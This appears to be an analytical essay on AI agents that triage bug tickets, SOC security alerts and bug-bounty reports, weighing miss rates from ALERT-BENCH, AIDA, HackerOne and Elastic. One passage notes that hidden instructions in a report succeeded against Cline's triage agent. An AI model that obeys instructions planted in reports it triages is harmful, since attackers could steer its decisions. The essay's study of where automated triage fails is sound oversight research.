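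Correct labels can go out of date. When Siavash and colleagues added tickets from EDK II's old bug tracker to the prompt, nine of the ten models became less accurate at setting priorities, and the best fell from 67.1 to 54.2 per cent. They suspect the project had changed its conventions. The note-taking bug could get a low severity because of a convention its developers have since dropped.

Severe bugs are also rare, and a program can score well by ignoring them. In *GitBugs*, Patil, Tao and Jadon (2025) trained a classifier to sort bugs in Cassandra, a database program, into four priorities. It was 82 per cent accurate. They also calculated an F1 score for each priority, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the bugs with that priority and wrongly includes few others. The score was 0.90 for "normal" bugs but averaged only 0.35 over all four priorities, so the other three must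 have averaged about 0.17. A classifier like this would probably rate the note-taking bug "normal" too.

The user might supply the missing evidence herself by commenting three days later that the lines were still gone when she reopened the file. A person who read that comment would probably raise the severity at once, but an agent that runs only when somebody opens or reopens a ticket, like the GitHub example described earlier, won't see it. Some research systems do reconsider the assignment as the discussion continues, which could help more with a report like this one than a better first guess would.

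After a reorganisation, a bug can go to the wrong team. Suppose the code that handles window size moved from the display team to a new editor team in the spring. The old tickets all point to the display team, and the model has almost no editor team tickets to learn from. Kiashemshaki and colleagues give a similar example, in which their model assigns a report of a window-resizing glitch to the wrong developer because the right one barely appears in the training data.

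An outdated list of valid names makes this worse, because the agent may be unable to give the right answer even if it works it out. In *TianoForge*, if the model names somebody who isn't on the list, the script substitutes the first person on it. If the note-taking project used the same rule and its outdated list lacked the editor team, the script would replace a correct choice of that team with a wrong one. Sending such cases to a person would be safer.

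The agent may also close the new report as a duplicate of an older ticket about text that flickers when the window changes size. The data-loss bug then gets the flicker's low priority, and the user's comment about the missing lines stays on a closed ticket. As with the two merged Firefox crashes, fixing one bug does not fix the other.

Duplicate bug reports are too common for projects to stop merging them. Patil and colleagues found that duplicates made up 28 per cent of reports for VS Code, a code editor, and 22 per cent for Firefox, though only 2 per cent for the database HBase. But similar summaries are an unreliable sign of a duplicate. When the researchers searched for known duplicates by comparing the meaning of the summaries, the ten closest matches included 61 per cent of them.

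*TianoForge* more strictly counts two bugs as duplicates only if they have the same root cause, and requires the model to leave them separate when in doubt. Even so, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of the new bugs as duplicates when the prompt included examples of old duplicates. Without those examples, three of the ten models made no false matches, so the risk depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

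If the report isn't merged, an inactivity timer may still close it. Many projects use a script that closes a ticket when nobody has commented on it for a set period, on the assumption that people will keep mentioning a problem that still matters. But a low-ranked bug gets little attention whether or not it is still there. The user may have given up and switched to another program, and other people may not have noticed that their notes are shorter.

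An agent can start the auto-close timer itself by asking the user for more details. If she doesn't reply, the script closes the ticket as incomplete without anyone having made a decision about the bug. A longer waiting period helps, but it is hard to know how long is enough. Patil and colleagues found that some bugs stay open for months or years, and their predictions of repair times were less accurate than guessing the average for every bug. They also found that low-priority bugs often end up closed as duplicates or left unresolved. That was surely right for some of them, but a serious bug wrongly ranked as low priority risks the same outcome.

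Finally, teams may keep passing the bug around without anyone taking responsibility for it. The display team finds that the screen refreshes correctly and passes the bug to the storage team. The storage team finds that autosave wrote exactly what the editor gave it, and sends the bug back. Neither team has looked at the code that deletes the lines. Kiashemshaki and colleagues cite bugs in Eclipse that were reassigned more than a dozen times and took up to 100 days to resolve.

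Handoffs can also hide the delay. If the tracker counts each transfer as activity, the inactivity timer keeps restarting and the ticket looks active. A limit on handoffs would at least expose the problem, but a team would still have to take the bug. One way to settle which team is the "bug council", which Torun and colleagues describe at the browser company Netscape in the 1990s. Developers, testers and marketing staff met every week, and once or twice a day near a release, to decide what to do about open bugs, so a bug that two teams kept passing back and forth would have come up with both present.

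## Security alerts closed as harmless

In a security operations centre (SOC), the volume of alerts creates pressure to close them. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes one company's network where Falco, a tool that watches what programs do on servers, raised 15,060 alerts in a week, all from six detection rules. That is about one alert every 40 seconds, and the company had other security tools too. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 22 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

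The best-known case of ignored alerts was a human error at the American retailer Target, where intruders stole the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press accounts, Target's detection software raised urgent alerts on 30 November and again around 2 December, as the intruders installed programs to send the data out. The alerts had only the generic name "malware.binary", and staff may have taken them for false alarms. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

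First-level triage at Target seems to have worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target says it didn't act on early signs of data breach* (2014) reports that a security team in Bangalore received the alerts of 30 November and passed them to head office in Minneapolis. Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow-up", so even a perfect triage agent in Bangalore would have made no difference.

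### How often agents close attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to measure how well agents do first-level triage. They took four days of logs recorded during a staged attack and replayed them through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system whose rules raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. The agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, look up the records of an address or user, count events, and look for unusual patterns. It must then close the alert or escalate it.

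The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The five agent designs all had the same tools and ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Design | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
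| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts and cost the least to run. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst.

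These miss rates are calculated per alert rather than per attack, so they overstate the danger. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two scans, in which the intruder's software tried one web address after another. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one of these scans, and an analyst would need only one of those 86 to discover the scan. But when an attack raises only one alert, an agent that misses the alert misses the attack. Newer models might do better with the same five designs.

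### Why they closed them

The most striking error was that agents treated an empty search as evidence of safety. For example, an agent might look up a suspicious address but search the wrong hour, find no records, and close the alert because nothing else seems to have happened. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0 and 27.6 per cent.

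Closing an alert after an empty search is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of those closures were correct. The other 211, or 18.4 per cent, were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0 per cent of the whole sample, so an empty search did not lower the odds of an attack.

Empty search results probably came mostly from poor searches, though some attack alerts may have no related records, which would make them hard for any agent. A later design by the same researchers searched the same logs and got an empty result in only ten of the 225 attack investigations, compared with between 97 and 208 for the five original designs. More searching didn't help unless the searches improved. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when every search found something, but only 11.9 per cent after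 two empty results.

Asking the agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. With Self-Refine, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong. Before the Chain-of-Verification review, the agent had escalated 137 alerts, including 121 attack alerts. Afterwards it escalated 136, including 67 attack alerts. An organisation that monitored only the total number of escalations would have missed the drop in escalated attack alerts.

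The likely reason is that the agent reviewed its decision in the same context where it had made it, with little new evidence. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed the decision, it had found no new record. Such a review can reinterpret the evidence, but it can't supply a record that a bad search missed.

The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although no one may look at an alert again once it is closed. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25 per cent. Four of the five designs had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

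### A design that makes closing harder

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work between three language-model agents and a piece of ordinary software.

1. The Strategist, an agent, reads the alert and requests a search.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the search and writes the result to the Investigation Ledger. The system can add entries to this record but never overwrite them. Each entry shows whether the search found records, found none or failed to run.
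3. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a proposed decision and cite the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary, another agent, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for gaps that could change it.
5. The Judge, also an agent, makes the decision or orders another round of searching to fill a specific gap. It must decide by the end of the third round.

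The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closure. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself. Some alerts may meet neither standard even after three rounds, and the Judge still has to either escalate or close them.

In one case, a user logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside connections, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

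On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1 per cent. It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, and only 12 of those escalations were false. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

An escalation rate of 18.4 per cent would overwhelm a large SOC, but the rate was that high mainly because 18 per cent of the sample were attack alerts. In a SOC that receives 20,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from attacks, AIDA would escalate about 19 attack alerts and some 235 harmless ones if its error rates held. It would wrongly close fewer than one attack alert a day, or about 1 in 32,000 closures, which is well within the limit of 1 in 10,000 calculated earlier for a review costing $50 and a missed attack costing $500,000.

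### Would the error rates hold?

There is reason to doubt it, because a script that read only the rule number attached to every alert could outscore AIDA on this sample. Two rules, both for failed requests to a web server, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would miss 2.2 per cent of attack alerts, escalate 17.6 per cent of all alerts and make no false escalations. Its F1 score would be 0.989, compared with 0.958 for AIDA.

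Nobody could have chosen those two rules without knowing the answers, and the script would be useless in a company where broken links set off the same rules every day. But its score suggests that the sample barely tests the hardest part of triage, which is telling harmless alerts from malicious ones raised by the same rule. AIDA's success is therefore less impressive, and it is more worrying that the other five designs missed over 40 per cent of attack alerts, since the sample was unusually easy.

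AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from later or different stages of the intrusion: all three from a scan for network services and one of two from an attempt to gain higher privileges. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate. Three of AIDA's seven total misses also involved log lines that were otherwise identical to harmless ones. Still, an intruder gaining privileges is usually a more urgent problem than one trying web addresses.

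AIDA's instructions also suited this sample. They tell the Strategist that in a scan, the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack, and that an alert isn't harmless just because there are no related events. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. That is a legitimate way to develop a system, but a test on the same recording can't show how well the instructions work elsewhere.

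It is also unclear how much the Adversary and the Judge contributed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system. Adding the other two agents reduced false escalations from five to one, but the system processed five and a half times as much text. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time cancelling a false escalation. It never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist would have closed, and it never requested a second round.

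The low miss rate therefore seems to come mostly from the Strategist's better searches and instructions, while the separate review mainly removed false alarms. Separate review is still much better than self-review. But for an organisation that can't afford all of AIDA, the cheapest improvement is probably to tell the agent what it can and can't conclude from an empty search, and to make it try another one.

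AIDA did well on a second recording, with a different attack and far fewer attack alerts. It missed one of about 20 of these and made two false escalations among 337 alerts. But with so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 1 and 24 per cent. The miss again came from thin evidence. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge read the same evidence and agreed to close the alert.

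The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. AIDA did as well on the 54 attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With Gemma4 31B it caught all 54 but made about 31 false escalations, and with Llama 3.1 8B it caught five. An organisation that changes the model behind its agent would need to test the agent again.

Both recordings come from the same family of datasets, and Tsegai and colleagues say that AIDA needs testing on independently collected SOC data. It also had no access to facts such as planned maintenance or an employee's role, which often determine whether an alert is harmless. The researchers present AIDA as support for analysts and do not recommend letting it decide alone.

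### Tests on other data

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX, described earlier, with a single agent that had the same tools. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.66 for the single agent. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2 per cent, against 24.9 per cent for the single agent. Four of the seven researchers worked for Fluency Security, a company in this business.

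They publish no miss rate, but the F1 score sets an upper limit on it. If *P* is the share of escalations that were right and *R* is the share of critical alerts caught, then

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

If every escalation was right, *P* is 1 and an F1 of 0.78 gives an *R* of 0.64, a miss rate of 36 per cent. If some escalations were wrong, the miss rate was lower. CORTEX therefore missed between none and about a third of the alerts that needed action. That range is too wide to support a decision about automatic closure.

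The definition of the false-positive rate is unclear, so the rate doesn't settle the question. Wei and colleagues say they calculate it from "non-actionable" verdicts that disagree with the correct answer. Taken literally, this counts wrongful closures rather than false alarms. The correct answers also came from the analysts who had originally handled the alerts, so if an analyst had wrongly closed an attack and CORTEX escalated it, CORTEX would have been marked wrong.

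Canale also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 in the simulated network described earlier, which had 26 types of attack. The models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms they saw, but also lost between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks. An attack counted as lost only if no alert about it was left for an analyst, so the high miss rates in ALERT-BENCH can't be dismissed as the result of repeated alerts about a few noisy scans.

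The results improved when a fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and left the model to judge the rest. In three simulated periods, the policy sent analysts 80 per cent of the detected attacks, and the model dismissed none of the 25 left to it. In three new periods, it dismissed four. The complete system found 61 per cent of all attacks in the original periods and 57 per cent in the new ones, but only 17 per cent of attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Most of those misses probably happened before any language model saw an alert, so a better triage agent could not have prevented them.

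### What security teams worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security operations centre (SOC) staff from 17 organisations who had used language models. Earlier research had found that SOC staff complained mostly about false alarms, but these practitioners were more afraid that a model would dismiss a real attack and nobody would check.

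The interviewers presented five risks, including invented facts, bias and data leaks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. One SOC manager said it develops when people find that the tool works and skip a review to save time. Nothing goes wrong, so they skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody has formally handed over to it. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check the model's output.

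They blamed time pressure and fatigue, among other things, and said people feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine. They also said junior analysts trust a model more readily than senior analysts do. This is a problem because junior analysts most need help and, according to some practitioners, only experts can reliably spot the model's errors.

Better agents could make over-reliance worse. In ALERT-BENCH, an analyst who reviewed all of AIDA's closures would have found one error in every 145. In the example with 20 attack alerts a day among 20,000, the analyst would find about one in every 32,000. Few people could stay alert through that many correct decisions, and a manager could reasonably question whether the reviews were worth paying for.

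Most of the practitioners wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to people. That is sensible when people have time to read what the model sends them. In a busy SOC, the extra escalations put more pressure on reviewers, and pressure is one of the reasons they gave for not checking properly. Rules about when a person must decide will have to account for this.

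The study records opinions, and its volunteers may have been unusually interested in language models. The interviewers also had over-reliance on their list, which could have made it more prominent. But the practitioners' account of how checking declines is plausible, and the benchmark results give them good reason to fear missed attacks.

### Results from live use

Organisations have started to use language models for live triage, but reports of the benefits often leave out missed attacks. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it had deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, such as the two-city login described earlier. The account includes no error rates. An analyst elsewhere tried language models for triage and found them too generic for customers' particular systems. At another SOC, a model kept flagging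 the nightly backups as possible data theft.

Thurner and colleagues also cite a study that followed 45 analysts in one SOC for ten months. The analysts sent 3,090 queries to a language model, mostly to interpret what they were seeing and gather context. They rarely used it to make important security decisions, so the study provides little evidence of how an agent would perform if it could close alerts.

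Wei and colleagues note that Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise agents that investigate alerts from start to finish and work much faster than people. The companies' claims about speed and coverage don't show how many real attacks the agents close as harmless.

Figures from older kinds of automation can also lack a miss rate. Some SOCs use risk-based alerting, which scores alerts by factors such as the importance of the affected machine. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* cites one SOC that reported a fall in its false-positive rate from 78 to 48 per cent. That would save analysts a lot of time, but the figure should be reported alongside the share of real threats that were missed.

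A SOC can also use its closures to adjust the detection rules. If an agent closes hundreds of alerts from one rule as harmless, the SOC will probably make that rule less sensitive. But if some of those closures were wrong, similar attacks will stop raising alerts, and a better agent installed later will never see them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this "suppression drift" and finds that the field still lacks a standard, auditable way to feed triage results back into detection without causing it. Tuning can greatly weaken detection even when it uses correct examples. In Canale's simulation, tuning the rules to ignore routine activity greatly reduced false alarms, but the system lost two thirds of its ability to find new types of attack.

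## Vulnerability and customer reports closed by an agent

A vulnerability report, unlike most security alerts, has an author who can object if somebody closes it. But the author is usually a stranger hoping for money or credit, so whoever triages the report has to judge a text written to persuade them. In 2026 language models let people write such reports with almost no effort, and some organisations responded by letting agents read and even close them.

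### More reports than people could handle

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. From April 2019 the project paid for vulnerability reports, an arrangement called a bug bounty, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the payments in January 2026. As he explains in *The pressure* and earlier posts, more than 15 per cent of reports had once turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Many of the others were AI inventions that took a long time to disprove.

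According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he had already tried to filter them by asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work either, because they could open a new account the next day.

Invented reports have nearly stopped since spring 2026, but the volume has grown. By then curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most described something real. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November, for example, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four, one of which proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Reports like these are harder to triage than invented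 ones because the bug usually exists and somebody has to work out whether it could hurt anyone.

curl's maintainers have not handed that work to an agent. They accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) recounts that no emergency followed. Stenberg says it is too early to know whether attackers gained anything. A pause at least doesn't dismiss any report, since the reporter can come back in August. From 26 October the project also moved reports of low and medium severity into its public issue tracker, where anybody can dispute the maintainers' assessment. Other programmes gave up for longer: Splunk mentions that the company Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one.

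Repairing flaws is often a tighter bottleneck than reading reports about them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* summarises an analysis of what happened to the findings of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that searched open-source code for flaws in spring 2026. In about nine weeks the programme reported 1,596 verified vulnerabilities, roughly 25 a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5 a day. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, but only about 6 per cent of the flaws had a patch when the analysts counted. That figure is a lower bound, because some maintainers publish fixes quietly, and many of the reports were only weeks old. A triage agent can only influence which flaws people repair first, so it can't close a gap of this kind.

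Most of the flaws left waiting will do no harm. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI helped to find in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. The number used will probably rise, since attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public. Even so, a programme that ignored all 1,061 would have been right about nearly every one, which is the problem with accuracy described earlier.

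### HackerOne's agents close reports themselves

According to the documentation of the bounty platform HackerOne, an agent reviews each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent may forward the report to the team that validates findings, or queue it for a human analyst with its own assessment attached. If it "has sufficient information and confidence", it can also act alone, by asking the researcher for more information or closing the report as a duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable.

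Lee says the company phased in automatic closure between July and September only after the agents had shown higher accuracy than its baseline. By November, agents were processing nearly half of all reports. He says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but gives no figures for either.

Even a very accurate agent would make many mistakes at this scale. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites the company as saying it received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, about a quarter of them valid. If agents closed half of all submissions and were wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would wrongly close about 235 reports a month. The same article puts critical and high-severity findings at 32 per cent of the valid submissions. About 8 per cent of all submissions are therefore both valid and serious, compared with one alert in 1,000 in the SOC example above, so an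 agent can't rely on nearly everything in the queue being harmless.

Wrongly closing reports as duplicates is a particular risk. Lee explains that researchers run the same AI scanners over the same open-source code, so their reports often overlap. Reports may also read alike when the flaws are different. According to HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, customers' teams reviewed its agent's duplicate recommendations and found 80 to 95 per cent of them correct. An agent that acted on every recommendation would therefore wrongly merge 5 to 20 per cent of those reports. HackerOne may automatically close only the surest matches, which would lower the error rate.

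The main safeguard is that a researcher can send an automatically closed report back to a person by commenting on it. Commenting takes almost no effort, and she doesn't have to convince the agent first. Customers can also reopen any closed report. But as with the closed Next.js issues, few objections would not mean few wrong closures. Somebody who has sent fifty machine-written reports may not read the replies, and a newcomer may assume that the platform's decision is right.

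HackerOne's guide to its validation agent says that people "retain full control" in all cases and can change any suggested outcome before it becomes final. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) likewise says that AI gives the best results when it amplifies human judgement rather than replacing it. Both descriptions fit a report that the agent forwards to an analyst, but not one that it closes within minutes, which a person may see only if somebody complains.

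Lee reports that in October HackerOne validated 92 per cent of new critical reports within 24 hours. That figure would presumably leave out any critical report that an agent had closed as informative, because nobody would have rated it critical.

### Elastic's agent recommends and a person decides

Elastic, a search and security software company and HackerOne customer, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. That comes to 700 to 1,400 hours for the half-year, roughly one full-time job, mostly spent on reports that the company eventually rejects. Elastic's agent costs about $2 per report.

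The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude and works through eight stages:

1. It summarises what the researcher claims.
2. It judges whether the claim describes a security flaw or a feature working as intended.
3. It asks who could realistically exploit the flaw, what access that attacker would already have, and whether the flaw would give them anything more.
4. It checks that Elastic maintains the product and still supports that version.
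5. It scores the severity under CVSS.
6. It decides whether a test could reproduce the flaw, and in what environment.
7. It recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting the report or asking for more information.
8. It challenges its own analysis, looking for signs that it has adopted the researcher's view of the flaw.

A second agent then reads the original report and forms its own assessment, including a severity score, before it sees the first agent's analysis. It can agree with that analysis, adjust details or disagree. If it disagrees, the process stops and an engineer receives both assessments. If the first agent recommended a test and the second doesn't object, the system builds a temporary copy of the software and tries the attack on it. This test confirms the finding about half the time.

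The results go into an internal comment on the report, and an engineer decides what to do. The agent cannot close a report or write to the researcher, which also limits what an attacker can achieve by hiding instructions in a report. This kind of attack succeeded against the triage agent of the coding tool Cline.

Elastic promises that a person decides every report, but this doesn't cover reports that HackerOne's AI closes first. Elastic's agent receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. If HackerOne's AI wrongly closes a report, Elastic's eight stages never run, and no Elastic engineer gets a recommendation to overrule. Elastic could still check the closed reports itself, but HackerOne's screening is meant to save it that work.

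### What 85 per cent agreement leaves out

Elastic tested its agent on 764 old reports with known outcomes, and the agent's decision matched the human one on 85 per cent of them. Elastic doesn't say how many of the other 115 or so were valid reports that the agent would have rejected.

Its earlier results allow a rough estimate. The company tuned the agent on a sample of 300 reports in five rounds. In each one it examined the errors and added rules to prevent them. Accuracy rose from 75 to 84 per cent and precision from 52 to 68 per cent. Precision here should mean the share of the agent's acceptances that people had also accepted. If *v* is the share of valid reports in the sample, the two final figures together imply that

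share of valid reports accepted = (1 − 0.16 ÷ *v*) ÷ 0.53.

Elastic doesn't publish *v*, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Valid reports among the 300 | Valid reports rejected | Share of valid reports rejected | Invalid reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 62% | 11 |
| 75 | 24 | 32% | 24 |
| 90 | 11 | 12% | 37 |

If a quarter of the reports in the sample were valid, as on HackerOne as a whole in March, the agent rejected about a third of the valid ones. At that rate, rejecting every report would have been 75 per cent accurate, the same as the agent before tuning. The agent's accuracy has since risen to a final 85 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how many valid reports it rejected either.

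When Elastic ran the agent on its full history of over 3,300 reports, it also found failures in particular categories that the 300 reports had not revealed. The agent was too sceptical of reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, and too ready to accept reports of injection flaws, where a program runs an attacker's input as a command. Its decisions about access control were the least reliable.

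A sample of this size can hide such a weakness. Suppose 40 of the 300 reports concern cross-site scripting and ten of those are valid. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting each valid report in the category, it still has about a one in seven chance of rejecting no more than one of the ten. A rarer category might contain only two valid reports. At the same rejection rate, the agent would get both right about half the time. Elastic draws a similar lesson and deserves credit for publishing the failures. But because it later adjusted the rules using its full history, the 764 test reports may not have been new to the system.

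In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether public HackerOne reports were valid. Given only the report text, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 9 per cent of valid reports and accepted 72 per cent of invalid ones.

They then tried to make it stricter, using only reports about leaked information. When they showed it similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections, it caught 86 per cent of the invalid reports instead of 29 per cent, and wrongly rejected 11 per cent of the valid ones instead of 13 per cent. Giving it a list of the systems each company had put in scope raised wrong rejections to 23 per cent and lowered overall accuracy from 78 to 70 per cent. Only a separate count of valid reports shows that the extra errors were wrong rejections. Newer models would probably do better.

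Neither HackerOne nor Elastic publishes such a count. HackerOne could report what share of valid reports its agents close, and how often a person reverses the closure after a comment. Elastic could report how often its agent recommends rejecting a valid report, and how often the engineer agrees. Both companies would also need to give these figures separately for serious flaws and for each category, since the average miss rate could be low even if the rate for the most important reports is high.

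### Whether a person's decision makes the errors harmless

Elastic argues that the agent's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety" because a person reviews every report before anything happens. That would be true if engineers made the same decisions as they would without the agent. But the system is supposed to cut the time they spend on each report from up to an hour to minutes, so they can't be repeating the whole investigation and must be relying on the summary for at least part of it.

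Suppose 250 of 1,000 reports are valid and the agent recommends rejecting 80 of the valid ones, as in the middle row of the table. If engineers examine each report from scratch and reverse nine in ten of the wrong recommendations, eight valid reports are closed. If they skim the summary and reverse half, 40 are closed. Fewer valid reports would be closed if the agent were more accurate, so its accuracy affects safety unless the review is perfect.

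The design makes wrong rejections hard to notice. The agent rejects roughly 70 per cent of reports, and most of those rejections are correct, so engineers get used to agreeing. The system also skips the reproduction test for reports the agent rejects. A failed test may alert an engineer to a wrong acceptance, but an engineer reviewing a wrong rejection has only the agent's argument to go on. Testing a random tenth of the rejections would cost less than $500 for the half-year at Elastic's prices, though some of those reports could not be reproduced automatically.

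The system cannot identify the 15 per cent of reports on which the agent would disagree with people, though Elastic says these "go straight to" those best equipped to judge them. It can hold reports on which its two agents disagree with each other, but when both make the same mistake, the engineer sees a confident recommendation backed by a second opinion. This is quite likely, since both agents use Claude and apply the same rules.

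The review also seems better at catching reports that the first agent took too seriously than reports it wrongly doubted. The mistakes that Elastic says the review caught were inflated severity scores, intended features mistaken for flaws, and severity ratings copied from the researcher, all of which make a report look more serious than it is. AIDA's separate review, described above, likewise removed false alarms but found no missed attacks.

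Production figures could look better without the agent improving. In the test on old reports, people had made their decisions before the agent existed, so it could not have influenced them. Engineers now read its recommendation first, and if they come to rely on it, they will agree with it more often. Elastic also plans to add their decisions to the agent's calibration data, so the agent would learn from decisions it had influenced. Having engineers decide a small share of reports before seeing the recommendation would give a cleaner measure. Even so, Elastic's arrangement is safer than automatic closure, because a person has at least one chance to notice a mistake.

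### Framing, past acceptance rates and reputation

Elastic found that the largest source of wrong decisions, by people as well as by the agent, was accepting the report's framing. In over 30 per cent of analyses, early versions of the agent adopted the researcher's language without checking it. If a report called a flaw critical, the agent tended to start by assuming it was. Bounties encourage researchers to exaggerate severity, since they pay more for severe flaws.

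Elastic gave the agent the historical acceptance rate for each category of flaw. Some rates are below 10 per cent and others are above 50. The agent requires stronger evidence in categories with low rates, and Elastic says this improved accuracy more than any other change.

Bayes' rule explains both the improvement and its cost:

odds that the report is valid = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence.

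Suppose a report contains evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a valid report as in an invalid one. If half of past reports in its category were valid, this one has a 91 per cent chance of being valid. If only 5 per cent were valid, the same evidence gives a 34 per cent chance. An agent that rejects everything below 50 per cent will accept the first report and reject the second. This is the most accurate policy, but it rejects every report like the second, and about one in three of those will be valid. Under the closing rule given earlier, the decision also depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do, and a rare kind of flaw may do a great deal.

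The agent can also mark a report down for a problem it has already ruled out. Elastic says some categories have low acceptance rates because researchers keep reporting intended features as flaws, and it gives the agent rules for recognising those features. Once the agent has established that a report isn't about an intended feature, the category's low acceptance rate is only weak evidence against the report, but the agent may still mark the report down because of it.

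Acceptance rates can change quickly, too. At curl, fewer than 5 per cent of reports in 2025 were real vulnerabilities, but Stenberg puts the average for 2026 above 11 per cent. If the new rate is 15 per cent, the report in the example has a 64 per cent chance of being valid. An agent still using last year's rate would put the chance at 34 per cent and reject the report. Past rates also reflect past mistakes, so a category of report that people wrongly dismissed for years would look less credible than it was.

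The flood of AI-assisted reports can include serious flaws, such as one that curl received on 15 September and that Anthropic's scanner had helped to find. A malicious server could make curl reuse memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. curl's maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that the project had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021.

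A cautious agent would have had reasons to reject the report. The attack works only if the victim uploads a file of about the right size to the attacker's server and the victim's memory is laid out in a particular way. Stenberg thinks it is extremely unlikely to succeed in practice. Elastic's third stage uses the label "theoretical" for flaws that need conditions unlikely to occur in production. The report did include a complete working demonstration, so a good agent would probably have recommended testing it. But the questions used to filter out far-fetched reports also make an agent more likely to reject a real attack that is rare and difficult.

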